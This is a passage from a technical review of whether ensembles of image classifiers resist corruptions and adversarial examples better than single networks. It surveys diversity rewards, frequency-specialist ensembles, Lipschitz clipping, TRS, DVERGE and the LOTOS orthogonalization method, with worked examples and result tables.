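| 1 | 81.35% | 84.06% | 2.7 | 15% | 82.81% |
| 2 | 75.49% | 78.46% | 3.0 | 12% | 77.43% |
| 3 | 70.13% | 73.13% | 3.0 | 10% | 72.18% |
| 4 | 63.79% | 66.48% | 2.7 | 7% | 65.31% |
| 5 | 53.51% | 56.05% | 2.5 | 5% | 55.09% |

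The ensemble's gain was somewhat larger on corrupted images than on clean ones, but it did not keep growing with severity. The single network's error rate rose much faster, from 10% to 46%, so the ensemble removed a shrinking share of the errors. This would happen if heavy corruption made the members share more of their mistakes. The scores combine noise with fog, blur and other corruptions, so they don't isolate the effect of random noise.

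The networks were also fairly weak. The ResNet-18 in *PRBench* reached 94.9% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images, about five points more than the single network here. Stronger networks may gain a different amount from averaging.

Training ten separate networks took 10.4 hours. Sakai and colleagues reduced this to 3.6 hours by training one parent network, copying it ten times, adding different random noise to the weights of each copy and retraining each copy for a quarter of the usual time. This ensemble was 0.3 points less accurate than the ten separate networks on clean pictures and about one point less accurate at every level of corruption. The copies may respond more alike to corruption because they came from the same parent. They were also slightly less accurate individually, which could explain part of the difference.

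### Rewarding diversity on random pictures

Mehrtens, González and Mukhopadhyay (2022), in *Improving robustness and calibration in ensembles with diversity regularization*, improved accuracy on corrupted images by rewarding diversity among ensemble members. Each ensemble had five ResNet-20 members, which are about forty times smaller than a ResNet-18 despite the name. They applied the reward to images of pure noise, with every color value drawn at random between 0 and 1. These images have no correct class, so members can disagree about them without making a mistake. Most such rewards act on the training images, where they can push a correct member toward a wrong answer.

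The measure of diversity is how close the members' scores are to being orthogonal, or at right angles to each other. For each random picture, the method scales every member's list of class scores to length 1 and places the lists side by side as the columns of a matrix $\tilde Y$. Training then adds a reward proportional to

$$\log\det(\tilde Y^{\top}\tilde Y).$$

For two members whose lists form an angle $\theta$, the determinant is $1-\cos^2\theta$. When the lists are at right angles, the determinant is 1 and its logarithm reaches its maximum of 0. If the cosine is 0.9, the determinant is 0.19 and the logarithm is −1.66. As the lists become parallel, the logarithm falls without limit. Unlike diversity in the usual sense, this measure doesn't show whether members err on different pictures.

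The next table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy, averaged over three runs. The corrupted images are at the highest severity. Mehrtens and colleagues tested ensembles of separate networks and two designs that need fewer resources: TreeNet, whose members share their early layers, and BatchEnsemble, whose members share most of their weights.

| Five members | Clean, no reward | Clean, reward | Corrupted, no reward | Corrupted, reward |
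|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate networks | 93.6% | 93.3% | 54.3% | 57.9% |
| TreeNet | 91.9% | 91.6% | 52.3% | 54.5% |
| BatchEnsemble | 90.5% | 90.4% | 51.2% | 54.5% |

For separate networks, the reward raised accuracy on corrupted images by 3.6 points and lowered it on clean ones by 0.3 points. Adding members without the reward had almost no effect, since an ensemble of 11 reached only 54.4% on corrupted images. Three other rewards, which act on the training images, changed the accuracy of separate networks on corrupted images by −0.5 to +0.6 points, which is less than the variation between runs.

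The improvement was much smaller on other datasets. On CIFAR-100, the reward raised the accuracy of separate networks on corrupted images from 30.0% to 30.6% but lowered clean accuracy from 72.6% to 70.8%. Mehrtens and colleagues suspect that five members are too few for 100 classes. With 20 members, a TreeNet gained 1.2 points on corrupted images and lost 0.2 on clean ones. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, TreeNet and BatchEnsemble gained 0.3 and 0.2 points on corrupted images.

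It is also unclear how much of the gain came from diversity. When Mehrtens and colleagues replaced the random pictures with real photographs from tinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, the TreeNet scored 52.0% on corrupted pictures, about the same as with no reward, so pushing the members apart on unfamiliar pictures was not enough to improve accuracy. They suggest that random pictures worked better because they were always new, while the photographs came from a limited collection. Quadrupling the number of random pictures raised the TreeNet's accuracy further, to 56.2%.

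Another possible explanation is that training on pure noise made each member individually more robust by changing how it processes noise. Measuring each member's own accuracy on noisy pictures would help separate the two effects. In the TreeNet experiments, the amount of disagreement also predicted the gain poorly. The ADP reward, which makes members spread their probabilities differently over the wrong classes, moved their predictions farther apart than the random pictures did, but its accuracy under corruption was one percentage point lower, at 53.5%. With only three runs, that difference could be due to chance.

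### Comparison with a larger network

The advantage of ensembles looks smaller when they are compared with a better single network instead of one of their own members. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) makes this comparison using the approach of Taori and colleagues, who credit a method only with the accuracy on shifted images beyond what its clean accuracy predicts. If diversity gives ensembles extra robustness, they should be more accurate on shifted images than single networks with the same clean accuracy.

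Abe and colleagues used 137 existing networks for CIFAR-10 and 78 for ImageNet. They also trained five copies of each of ten network designs on CIFAR-10 and three designs on ImageNet, and combined the copies into ensembles of four. They plotted clean accuracy against accuracy on CINIC-10, which contains shrunken ImageNet pictures of the CIFAR-10 classes, and on ImageNetV2, a newly collected test set for ImageNet. Ensembles and single networks followed nearly the same lines, with coefficients that differed by at most 1%. Ensembles that mixed different designs had no extra robustness either.

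In one closely matched pair, an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks reached 94.26% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 pictures and 86.10% on CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of similar photographs. A single, wider network reached 94.28% and 86.26%. The ensemble and the wider network also helped on much the same pictures. For each picture, Abe and colleagues measured how much each reduced the squared error of the predicted probabilities compared with a single ResNet-18. The two sets of improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on clean pictures and 0.76 on CIFAR-10.1.

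The evidence is less precise for corrupted images. Abe and colleagues tested brightness, contrast, fog and Gaussian noise from ImageNet-C at three severities. Under strong corruption, even single networks no longer follow a clear line, but the results for ensembles and single networks still "heavily overlap". This overlap rules out a large advantage for ensembles, but the scatter could hide an advantage of one or two points.

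Sakai and colleagues' ensemble gained more accuracy on corrupted images than on clean ones, but a better single network might have done the same. In Abe and colleagues' results, when one network was more accurate than another on clean images, its advantage was often slightly larger on shifted images. Testing this on CIFAR-10-C would require a single network that matches the ensemble's 91.58% clean accuracy.

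Abe and colleagues also tested whether ensemble members disagree unusually often on shifted images. Members disagreed more on these images, but each member was also less certain. After accounting for that uncertainty, the difference almost disappeared on the newly collected images. Some synthetic corruptions were exceptions, including the most severe Gaussian noise for an ensemble of DenseNet-169 networks. Strong noise may therefore sometimes cause more disagreement than the members' uncertainty explains, but the effect was inconsistent across networks and corruptions.

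Abe and colleagues regard ensembles as a simple and reliable way to improve accuracy, since finding a single network that performs equally well can take work. They conclude that the choice should depend on practical matters such as the computing budget, because an ensemble has no robustness that a better single network lacks.

### Stronger members or more varied ones

Abe and colleagues (2023) found that rewarding diversity usually made ensembles of large networks less accurate on ordinary test images, while it helped most ensembles of small ones. The same pattern held on CIFAR-10.1. On most of the images where the reward increased diversity, an ensemble trained without it would already have labeled the image correctly.

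Mixing different network designs avoids this problem, because each member can train normally. Abe and colleagues formed 1,050 mixed ensembles for CIFAR-10 and 427 for ImageNet, each with four networks of similar accuracy. They measured the loss of these ensembles on the ordinary test sets and on CINIC-10 and ImageNet-C. When the members were equally good, mixed ensembles generally did slightly better than ensembles of a single design. But the best ensembles had the strongest members, which made very similar predictions, so replacing members with better ones helped more than choosing members that differed.

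Ensembles kept improving as Abe and colleagues made the member ResNets wider or deeper, while diversity first increased and then decreased. Among the larger networks, the improvement came entirely from better members.

Rosales, Munoz and Paulitsch (2023), in *Exploring Resiliency to Natural Image Corruptions in Deep Learning using Design Diversity*, reached a similar result with other corruptions. They trained 14 ImageNet models, including convolutional networks and vision transformers, and tested all 364 possible ensembles of three. The test pictures carried lines, checkerboards, cloudy "plasma" patterns or distortions that resemble water drops. For each ensemble, they measured how much more accurate it was than its best member and compared this gain with three possible predictors:

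- the members' average accuracy on clean validation pictures;
- disagreement, the share of pictures that one of two members labels correctly and the other does not;
- attribution diversity, the degree to which members rely on different pixels.

Members' average accuracy was the best predictor of how much an ensemble gained on corrupted images, followed by attribution diversity. Ensembles whose members disagreed more tended to gain less, probably in part because Rosales and colleagues measured the gain against the ensemble's best member. A member much weaker than the others disagrees with them often and also makes it harder for the ensemble to beat its best member. Majority voting made this problem worse, because two weak members can outvote a strong one. On clean images, most of the 364 ensembles were less accurate with majority voting than their best member was alone.

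The choice of single network could matter far more than these gains. The next table gives ImageNet accuracy for several of the networks that Rosales and colleagues tested individually.

| Network | Weights | Clean | Lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 26 million | 75.9% | 35.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 60 million | 78.3% | 40.2% |
| ResNeXt-101 | 83 million | 82.9% | 51.9% |
| Swin tiny (transformer) | 28 million | 81.3% | 55.3% |
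| DeiT-base (transformer) | 87 million | 83.3% | 64.1% |

Swin tiny was more accurate than ResNeXt-101 under this corruption, although it had a third as many weights and lower clean accuracy. Clean accuracy alone therefore doesn't determine robustness when designs differ this much.

Rosales and colleagues also trained ensembles of three ResNet-50 networks with several rewards for diversity. Explicit rewards for different predictions did not improve accuracy on the corrupted images. A combined loss, with a weight of 0.2 on the ensemble's loss and 0.8 on the members' average loss, did better on three of the four corruptions. This is the loss that Jeffares and colleagues studied, with a diversity weight of $\beta=0.2$, so it rewards diversity only mildly. Jeffares and colleagues found that a weight of 1 harmed ImageNet ensembles, and a small weight may avoid the damage. Rosales and colleagues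 did not test random noise, so their result doesn't establish a benefit against sensor noise.

### Specialists for high and low frequencies

Different kinds of training tend to protect against different corruptions. Gaussian augmentation, for example, improves accuracy on noisy images but reduces it on foggy ones. *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (Saikia, Schmid and Brox, 2021) therefore uses an ensemble that averages the predictions of two specialist models. One trains on images with Gaussian noise and blur, which mainly affect high frequencies, and the other on images with altered contrast, which mainly affects low frequencies. Both also train with AugMix, which blends several randomly altered versions of each image.

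The high-frequency specialist has an additional penalty on its first layer. It applies to each feature map $x$, the grid of values that one filter produces, and adds up the differences between neighboring values:

$$\sum_{i,j}\big(|x_{i,j+1}-x_{i,j}| + |x_{i+1,j}-x_{i,j}|\big).$$

Noise makes neighboring values differ, so the penalty favors filters that respond less to noise. The penalty acts at the start of the network, where Yang and colleagues also found their treatment most effective. For a single ResNet-18 trained with AugMix on 100 ImageNet classes, it reduced the average error on corrupted images from 40.9% to 35.9%. But it raised the error on clean images from 11.8% to 14.8% and made the network less accurate under low-frequency corruptions such as fog.

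The table compares pairs of networks on the same 100 classes. The figures are plain error rates, without division by AlexNet's errors.

| Pair of networks, all trained with AugMix | Clean error | Corruption error |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 10.9% | 39.1% |
| Both with noise, blur and contrast | 11.0% | 29.0% |
| One with noise and blur, the other with contrast | 11.4% | 28.4% |
| The same specialists, with the penalty on the first | 11.7% | 25.9% |

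In the last row, the two specialists had corruption errors of 31.5% and 39.1% on their own. Averaging them reduced the error by 5.6 points compared with the better one, whereas averaging two ordinary AugMix networks gained only 1.8 points over one. Averaging can therefore reduce error substantially when the members have different weaknesses, probably because the network less affected by a given corruption stays more confident and so has more influence on the average.

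However, most of the improvement over the ordinary pair came from the additional training pictures. Specialization alone lowered the error by only 0.6 points, from 29.0% to 28.4%. The penalty lowered it by another 2.5 points, but the table has no pair in which both networks were trained with the penalty on all the training pictures, so it does not show whether the penalty works better in a specialist than in both members.

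On the full ImageNet dataset, Saikia and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks with AugMix and a second method of altering the training images. The specialists' mean corruption error was 47.9, compared with 51.9 for two networks without specialization and 53.6 for one. Their clean error was also lower, at 22.7% compared with 24.0% for the other pair. But the other pair had not trained on the additional noise, blur and contrast changes, so the four-point advantage again reflects both specialization and more varied training. ImageNet-C also includes noise, blur and contrast changes, so the test is less independent of the training than Hendrycks and Dietterich intended.

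Photographs taken in real weather provide a more independent test. Saikia and colleagues cut objects out of road photographs taken in fog, rain, snow and sandstorms. A single network misclassified 16.4% of them, two networks without specialization 16.2%, and two specialists 14.5%. The specialists made fewer errors than the unspecialized pair in all four conditions. The difference was largest in snow, at 10.6% against 13.5%, and slight in rain, at 10.6% against 10.8%.

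### Where the two sides disagree

Abe and colleagues accept that ensembles beat their average member and that they can do so only if the members differ. Mehrtens and colleagues do not compare their ensembles with larger single networks. Most of the findings on the two sides are therefore compatible.

The clearest conflict is over the 3.6-point gain on CIFAR-10-C. The diversity reward raised accuracy on corrupted images while slightly lowering clean accuracy, which is the kind of extra robustness that Abe and colleagues did not find in ordinary ensembles. However, their 2023 study allows that diversity rewards can help when the networks are small or when the method uses additional training data. Both exceptions apply to the experiment by Mehrtens and colleagues, which combined small networks with random images. They also tested a deeper network, ResNet-44, and the reward raised a TreeNet's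 accuracy under corruption from 51.0% to 54.6%, but ResNet-44 is still much smaller than ResNet-18.

It is still disputed whether a reward on random pictures would also help large networks, and whether it works by making members differ or by making each one more robust. A useful test would include an ensemble whose members all train on correctly labeled noisy pictures. In experiments by Yin and colleagues, this training raised a single network's average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C by 5.6 points. A diversity method would need to add to that gain to justify its extra complexity.

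The two largest gains from diversity methods, those of Mehrtens and colleagues and Saikia and colleagues, both came from training that included altered or random images. Rewarding diversity only on the usual training images mostly failed on strong networks, although the combined loss of Rosales and colleagues is a partial exception. This suggests that diversity helps against corruption mainly when training shapes how the ensemble members respond to disturbed inputs.

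Apart from the 2025 study by Sakai and colleagues, these experiments date from 2021 to 2023, and most of the networks were much smaller than current pretrained image encoders. The finding that diversity shrinks as networks grow suggests that large encoders would gain less from averaging. But this finding comes from ResNets trained from scratch, and encoders pretrained on different data could differ from one another in ways those networks did not.

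## Why Lipschitz bounds make ensemble members more alike, and how LOTOS responds

*Training Robust Ensembles Requires Rethinking Lipschitz Continuity* (Ebrahimpour Boroojeny, Sundaram and Chandrasekaran, 2025) found that clipped networks share more of their weaknesses under attack than ordinary networks do. This is a problem for an ensemble of clipped networks. Clipping limits each member's response to a disturbance, but averaging should cancel only the part of the remaining response that differs between members. The paper's remedy, LOTOS (Layer-wise Orthogonalization for Training Robust Ensembles), clips the members and also trains them to be sensitive to different directions.

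### The transferability rate

An adversarial example transfers if an attacker computes it to fool one network and it also fools another. Let $x$ be a clean picture with label $y$, and let $x'$ be the version that an attack on network $F$ produces. The transferability rate from $F$ to a second network $G$ is

$$T(F\to G) = \mathbb{P}\big[\,G(x')\ne y \;\big|\; F(x)=G(x)=y,\; F(x')\ne y\,\big].$$

The rate covers only pictures that both networks classified correctly before the attack and that $F$ misclassified after it. *TRS* (2021), an earlier paper on robust ensembles, instead counts the pictures that both networks classified correctly before the attack and misclassified after it, as a share of all pictures.

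Clipping can raise the transferability rate while lowering the joint share. Suppose two networks both classify 1,000 pictures correctly. An attack on the first network fools it on 900 of them, and 450 of these altered pictures also fool the second, so the transferability rate is 50% and the joint share is 45%. After clipping, the attack fools the first network on only 500 pictures, and 350 of these also fool the second. The transferability rate has risen to 70%, but the joint share has fallen to 35%.

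### Clipped networks under attack

Ebrahimpour Boroojeny and colleagues trained ensembles of three ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and held the spectral norm of every layer at a chosen value $C$. They attacked each network with 50 steps of PGD, changing each color value by at most 0.04, and tested the resulting adversarial examples on the other two. As they lowered $C$, each network became more robust on its own, but the transferability rate between networks rose. They saw the same trend with and without batch normalization, which can undo much of the clipping.

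They attribute this to clipping reducing the set of functions that training can produce, which makes separately trained networks more likely to end up with similar decision boundaries. A higher transferability rate doesn't prove this, however. If clipping makes a network harder to fool, the attack succeeds mainly on pictures that the network was already close to misclassifying. Other networks are probably close to misclassifying many of these pictures too, so the rate could rise even if the networks had not become more alike.

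A better test keeps the attack fixed and changes the target. In a black-box attack, the attacker can't see the target's weights, so they train their own network, called a surrogate, and use the examples that fool it against the target. The table shows how three kinds of ensemble performed against different surrogates, all without batch normalization. Each figure is 1 minus the transferability rate from the surrogate to the ensemble. The paper calls this robust accuracy, but the measure excludes images on which the attack failed to fool the surrogate.

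| Surrogate | Original ensemble | Clipped at 1 | LOTOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 19.3% | 39.0% | 43.8% |
| Clipped at 1.5 | 13.1% | 19.8% | 27.1% |
| Clipped at 1.2 | 13.2% | 15.9% | 22.9% |
| Clipped at 1.0 | 13.6% | 13.9% | 20.5% |
| Clipped at 0.8 | 15.7% | 12.9% | 18.5% |

Clipping doubled robust accuracy against an ordinary surrogate, but gave almost no advantage against a surrogate clipped at the same value. The clipped ensemble did worse than the original against a surrogate clipped at 0.8. All ensembles in a row face examples from the same surrogates, so a selection of easy targets can't explain why the advantage disappears. This is good evidence that clipped networks share weaknesses that are less common in ordinary networks.

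Clipping also lowered scores in two other tests. It reduced the score of ensembles of the larger ResNet-50 from 27.0% to 23.7%. For ResNet-18 ensembles, the score fell from 20.4% to 17.9% when the attack limited the total length of the perturbation to 0.04, instead of limiting the change to each color value.

### A bound on the difference in loss

Ebrahimpour Boroojeny and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument, their Proposition 3.3. Let $R_F(x)$ be the average loss of network $F$ on clean pictures and $R_F(x')$ its average loss on the attacked versions. If both networks' losses have a Lipschitz constant of at most $L$ and the perturbation is no longer than $\varepsilon$, then

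$$|R_F(x')-R_G(x')| \;\le\; 2L\varepsilon + |R_F(x)-R_G(x)|.$$

The proof is that the perturbation can change each network's loss by at most $L\varepsilon$, and therefore the difference between the two losses by at most $2L\varepsilon$. A smaller $L$ thus forces the two average losses closer together, which the researchers take as a sign that transfer may increase.

The proposition doesn't prove that it will. Two networks can have similar losses because both resist the attack. Suppose that $L=1$, $\varepsilon=0.1$, and both networks have a clean loss of 0.1 on every picture. Neither loss can then exceed 0.2, which corresponds to a probability of 82% for the correct class, so the attack fools neither network and there is nothing to transfer. Average losses also don't show which pictures each network gets wrong. Two networks that fail on different halves of the attacked pictures can have the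 same average loss and a transferability rate of zero.

The bound is also loose at the attack sizes in the experiments. On a CIFAR-10 image, changing each of the 3,072 color values by 0.04 gives a perturbation of length 2.2. With $L=1$, the proposition allows one network's loss to rise by 2.2, enough to cut the probability of the correct class from nearly 100% to 11%, while the other's loss stays the same. The evidence that clipping increases transfer therefore comes from the experiments.

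### Smoothness in earlier work

*TRS* comes to what looks like the opposite conclusion, that smooth models reduce transfer. But "smooth" there describes how quickly the slope of the loss changes, whereas the Lipschitz constant limits the slope itself. A loss $\ell$ is $\beta$-smooth if

$$\|\nabla\ell(x_1)-\nabla\ell(x_2)\| \le \beta\,\|x_1-x_2\|$$

for every pair of inputs. The function $100x$ has the same slope everywhere, so $\beta=0$, although its Lipschitz constant is 100. The function $\sin(100x)/100$ has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but its slope swings between 1 and −1 over very short distances, and $\beta=100$.

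A small $\beta$ matters because most methods compare the members' gradients at the training images. When $\beta$ is small, gradients that are perpendicular at an image stay almost perpendicular at nearby inputs.

This difference in definitions doesn't fully remove the conflict, because the theory in *TRS* also involves the size of the gradient. Its upper bound for an attack that aims at a particular wrong class is

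$$\mathbb{P}[\text{both fooled}] \le \frac{\xi_F+\xi_G}{\ell_{\min} - \varepsilon B\Big(1+\sqrt{\tfrac{1+S}{2}}\Big) - \beta\varepsilon^2}.$$

Here $\xi_F$ and $\xi_G$ are the average clean losses, $\ell_{\min}$ is the smallest loss that either network assigns to the wrong class on a clean picture, and $S$ is the largest cosine between the two networks' gradients. $B$, the largest length of either gradient, is a Lipschitz constant of the loss. Suppose the average losses are 0.1, $\ell_{\min}=4$, $\varepsilon=0.5$, $B=2$ and $\beta=1$. With $S=1$, the bound is 11.4%. Making the gradients perpendicular everywhere lowers it to 9.8%, while halving $B$ instead lowers it to 7.3%.

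According to this bound, a lower Lipschitz constant should reduce transfer. The two papers are still compatible, because *TRS* uses the joint probability that a picture fools both networks. A lower Lipschitz constant makes the attack fail more often on the first network, which can reduce this probability even if the examples that succeed there transfer more often.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *On the Certified Robustness for Ensemble Models and Beyond*, also assume a limit on $\beta$. They ask when no perturbation up to length $r$ can change an ensemble's label. For members with equal weights, let $\bar m$ be the average score gap between the correct class and another class, and $\bar g$ the average of the members' gradients of that gap. The label is safe if, for every other class,

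$$\|\bar g\| \le \frac{\bar m}{r} - \beta r,$$

and it can be safe only if $\|\bar g\| \le \bar m/r + \beta r$. When $\beta=0$, the two conditions are the same and give the distance to a flat boundary, $\bar m/\|\bar g\|$. As with linear members, varied gradients make $\|\bar g\|$ smaller and the safe distance larger. Shrinking every member's gradient would also help, but the researchers avoid relying on that because it limits what the networks can learn.

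Averaging alone added little certified protection. With randomized smoothing on CIFAR-10, a single network had a certified accuracy of 21.9% at radius 1.5, and an ordinary ensemble of three had 24.2%. Training the ensemble to have varied gradients and large margins raised this to 30.3%.

### Diversity methods built against attacks

Several earlier methods make members differ to stop adversarial examples from transferring between them. One is ADP, the reward from Pang and colleagues (2019) that Mehrtens and colleagues later tested on corrupted images. Gradient misalignment, from Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), penalizes members whose loss gradients point in similar directions. *DVERGE* (2020) slightly alters a picture so that a layer of one member responds as if to a different picture, and trains the other members to keep the original label. *Understanding and Improving Ensemble Adversarial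 Defense* (2023) gives DVERGE's full loss, which sums such terms over all the other members.

*TRS* uses two penalties in training. The first is the absolute value of the cosine between two members' loss gradients, which is lowest when the gradients are perpendicular. Without the absolute value, it would be lowest when the gradients pointed in opposite directions, so any change that helped one member would harm the other. The second penalizes the slope of the loss at the steepest point found near each training picture.

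The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the attacker had access to the whole ensemble. The number after each attack's name is the largest change the attack could make to a color value.

| Training | One-step attack, 0.02 | PGD, 0.01 | PGD, 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | 58.8% | 9.0% | 0.1% |
| Gradient misalignment | 19.2% | 8.3% | 0.6% |
| DVERGE | 63.8% | 37.1% | 10.5% |
| TRS, cosine penalty only | 56.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
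| TRS, slope penalty only at the pictures themselves | 35.8% | 15.7% | 0.5% |
| TRS, full method | 44.2% | 50.5% | 15.1% |

Perpendicular gradients alone gave no protection against PGD, although they seemed to work well against a one-step attack. This fits the theory, because PGD can follow the gradients as they change. The slope penalty probably accounts for much of the remaining protection, but it also limits the size of the gradient, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of a small $\beta$ from that of a small Lipschitz constant. The ranking also depends on the attack. Ebrahimpour Boroojeny and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Gao and colleagues in which DVERGE withstood attacks designed for ensembles better than TRS did.

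### How LOTOS works

LOTOS compares the weights of the members' layers instead of their gradients or predictions. Any weight matrix $A$ has a singular value decomposition,

$$A = \sigma_1u_1v_1^{\top} + \sigma_2u_2v_2^{\top} + \dots,$$

in which the layer stretches the input direction $v_i$ by the factor $\sigma_i$ and turns it into the output direction $u_i$. The largest factor is $\sigma_1$, so a perturbation along $v_1$ changes the layer's output more than any other of the same length. If two members have the same $v_1$, a perturbation that exploits one probably also has a strong effect on the other.

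Training proceeds as follows:

1. Clip every layer of every member to a spectral norm of $C$, usually 1. The clipping algorithm already keeps track of $v_1$, so LOTOS gets it for free.
2. For each pair of members, take two matching layers, $A$ from one member and $B$ from the other, with top directions $v_1$ and $v_1'$.
3. Feed $B$'s top direction into $A$ and $A$'s top direction into $B$, and measure the lengths of the outputs, $\|Av_1'\|$ and $\|Bv_1\|$.
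4. Penalize any length above a threshold called mal, for "maximum allowed length".

With the $k$ top directions of each layer and weights $w_i$ that don't increase with $i$, the penalty for one pair of layers is

$$S_k = \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\Big(\max(\|Av_i'\|-\text{mal},\,0) + \max(\|Bv_i\|-\text{mal},\,0)\Big).$$

For an ensemble of $N$ members with $M$ matching layers, the full loss is

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N} L_{\text{CE}}(F_i(x),y) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{MN(N-1)}\sum_{z<j}\sum_{l=1}^{M} S_k^{(l)}(F_z,F_j).$$

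The first term is the members' average cross-entropy loss, so each member still learns to classify pictures by itself. The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, which doesn't depend on the training pictures. Unlike a reward for diverse predictions, the penalty doesn't directly push members away from correct answers, although it restricts which weights they can use.

LOTOS makes layers of different members orthogonal to each other. This is different from using the orthogonal layers common in Lipschitz-bounded networks, and the two ideas conflict because LOTOS needs layers that stretch some directions more than others. A square orthogonal layer stretches every direction by a factor of exactly 1, so $\|Av_1'\|$ would be 1 for any direction $v_1'$, and training could not bring it below a threshold of 0.8.

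### A two-by-two example

Suppose two members have first layers with two inputs and two outputs, and both start with the same weights:

$$A = B = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 0 & 0.2\end{pmatrix}.$$

Both layers have spectral norm 1 and top direction $(1,0)$. Each layer stretches the other's top direction by 1, so with mal = 0.8 and $w_1=1$ the penalty is $0.2+0.2=0.4$.

Training can lower the penalty by turning $B$'s top direction by an angle $\theta$, to $(\cos\theta,\sin\theta)$. The length of $A$'s output is then

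$$\|Av_1'\| = \sqrt{\cos^2\theta + 0.04\sin^2\theta},$$

and by symmetry $\|Bv_1\|$ is the same.

| Angle between top directions | Response to the other's top direction | Penalty, mal = 0.8 | Penalty, mal = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| 38° | 0.8 | 0 | 1.2 |
| 90° | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

A perturbation of length 0.5 along $A$'s top direction changes $A$'s output by 0.5. It changes $B$'s output by 0.4 if $B$'s top direction is 38° from $A$'s, and by 0.1 if the two directions are at right angles. With mal = 0.8, the value in the main experiments, LOTOS therefore requires only a modest difference between the layers. With mal below 0.2, increasing the angle between their top directions would not be enough, and training would also have to shrink the layers' weaker response of 0.2.

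Turning $B$ doesn't change its total response to random noise. Its singular values are still 1 and 0.2, so noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ in each input still produces output noise with a typical length of $1.02\sigma$. In this example, LOTOS could help against random noise only by making the two members' responses less correlated.

### Why one direction may be enough

A layer in a real network has thousands of singular vectors, and separating only the top pair might leave the others aligned. Ebrahimpour Boroojeny and colleagues argue that convolutional layers avoid this problem. A convolution applies the same short filter everywhere, so its response changes gradually with spatial frequency. If the filter hardly responds to one wave pattern, it also responds weakly to waves of similar frequency.

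In a one-dimensional example with 32 pixels, making two filters orthogonal in one direction also makes them nearly orthogonal in several others. One filter averages each pixel with its neighbor, and the other takes half their difference. The difference filter responds most to the pattern that alternates between bright and dark, which the averaging filter turns into zero. The averaging filter also shrinks waves of the next three lower frequencies to 0.10, 0.20 and 0.29 of their amplitude.

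Their Theorem 4.1 makes this precise for convolutions with one input channel and one output channel that wrap around at the edges of the picture. If $\|Av_1'\| \le \epsilon$, then for $B$'s $p$-th singular vector

$$\|Av_p'\| \le \sqrt{\epsilon^2 + \pi\|f\|^2T^2\,\frac{p}{n}},$$

where $f$ is $A$'s filter, $T$ is the number of weights in it, and $n$ is the number of input values.

The guarantee covers few directions in practice. For a 3 × 3 filter on a 32 × 32 picture, $T=9$ and $n=1024$. If $\|f\|^2=0.5$ and $\epsilon=0$, the bound is 0.50 for the second singular vector and exceeds 1 from the ninth onward. Clipping already limits every response to 1, so the theorem adds nothing for those remaining thousand or so vectors. The proof also assumes that $B$'s strongest directions correspond to neighboring values in $A$'s list of responses, which might not be true because a filter can respond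 strongly to two very different frequencies.

The experiments give better support for using one direction. Raising $k$ from 1 to 15 lowered the transferability rate by less than one percentage point, and at $k=20$ both training and transferability got worse, perhaps because the penalty became too restrictive. The choice of direction mattered, because when the researchers replaced the top singular vectors with random ones, the transferability rate was only slightly lower than with clipping alone.

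Applying LOTOS to the first layer alone lowered transferability about as much as applying it to all convolutional layers. One likely reason is that every member's first layer receives the same picture, so a direction there means the same thing for all members. Deeper in the network, the tenth input of a layer may represent an edge in one member and a color in another, so perpendicular directions there may not reflect a real difference. Using only the first layer also allows ensembles to combine different designs. LOTOS reduced transferability in an ensemble of a ResNet-18, a ResNet-34 and a DLA network, which is a more complex convolutional design.

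### Results under black-box attack

The main experiments used ensembles of three models with batch normalization. The attacks came from both original and clipped surrogates, and the figures are averages over 18 combinations of surrogate and ensemble. Each cell gives clean accuracy followed by robust accuracy, calculated as 1 minus the transferability rate.

| Ensemble | Original | Clipped at 1 | LOTOS |
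|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 95.3% / 30.3% | 94.7% / 35.2% | 94.6% / 36.3% |
| DLA, CIFAR-10 | 95.4% / 26.7% | 95.2% / 32.8% | 95.1% / 34.5% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 77.2% / 15.2% | 76.6% / 18.9% | 76.6% / 20.2% |
| DLA, CIFAR-100 | 77.1% / 16.5% | 78.8% / 19.4% | 78.3% / 21.0% |

Most of the improvement came from clipping. LOTOS added between 1.1 and 1.7 points in all four comparisons. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the 1.1-point gain is close to the variation between runs, but LOTOS probably has a small real effect because it improved the result in every comparison. Clean accuracy with LOTOS was at most half a point lower than with clipping alone.

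The effect was larger without batch normalization, where clipping controls the layers more precisely. The next table shows how robust accuracy changed with the number of ResNet-18 members on CIFAR-10.

| Members | Original | Clipped at 1 | LOTOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.1% | 26.2% | – |
| 3 | 16.4% | 26.4% | 32.2% |
| 9 | 17.0% | 27.5% | 45.1% |

An ensemble of nine clipped networks was barely more robust than a single one, which fits the claim that clipped members fail on the same inputs. But ordinary ensembles gained just as little from additional members, so clipping did not remove a benefit that ordinary ensembles had. Only the LOTOS ensembles improved substantially as they grew. Individual LOTOS members were less robust than clipped ones, so the gain must come from differences between the members.

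LOTOS kept its advantage over clipping alone, scoring 3.7 to 7.4 points higher under PGD at half and twice the usual strength, AutoAttack, and MORA, an attack designed for ensembles. However, none of the surrogates was trained with LOTOS. Clipped ensembles did well against attacks from ordinary surrogates but badly against attacks from clipped ones, so an attacker who knew about the defense might do better with a LOTOS surrogate.

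LOTOS can also be combined with other defenses, sometimes with a large loss of clean accuracy. Adding it to TRS raised the robust accuracy of ResNet-18 ensembles from 30.8% to 41.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 12.3% to 20.7% on CIFAR-100, but clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 73.3% to 67.2%. Adversarial training had a much larger effect than LOTOS. It gave ResNet-18 ensembles a robust accuracy of 60.1% on CIFAR-10, which rose to 60.9% with clipping and 61.7% with LOTOS.

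### Training cost and follow-up work

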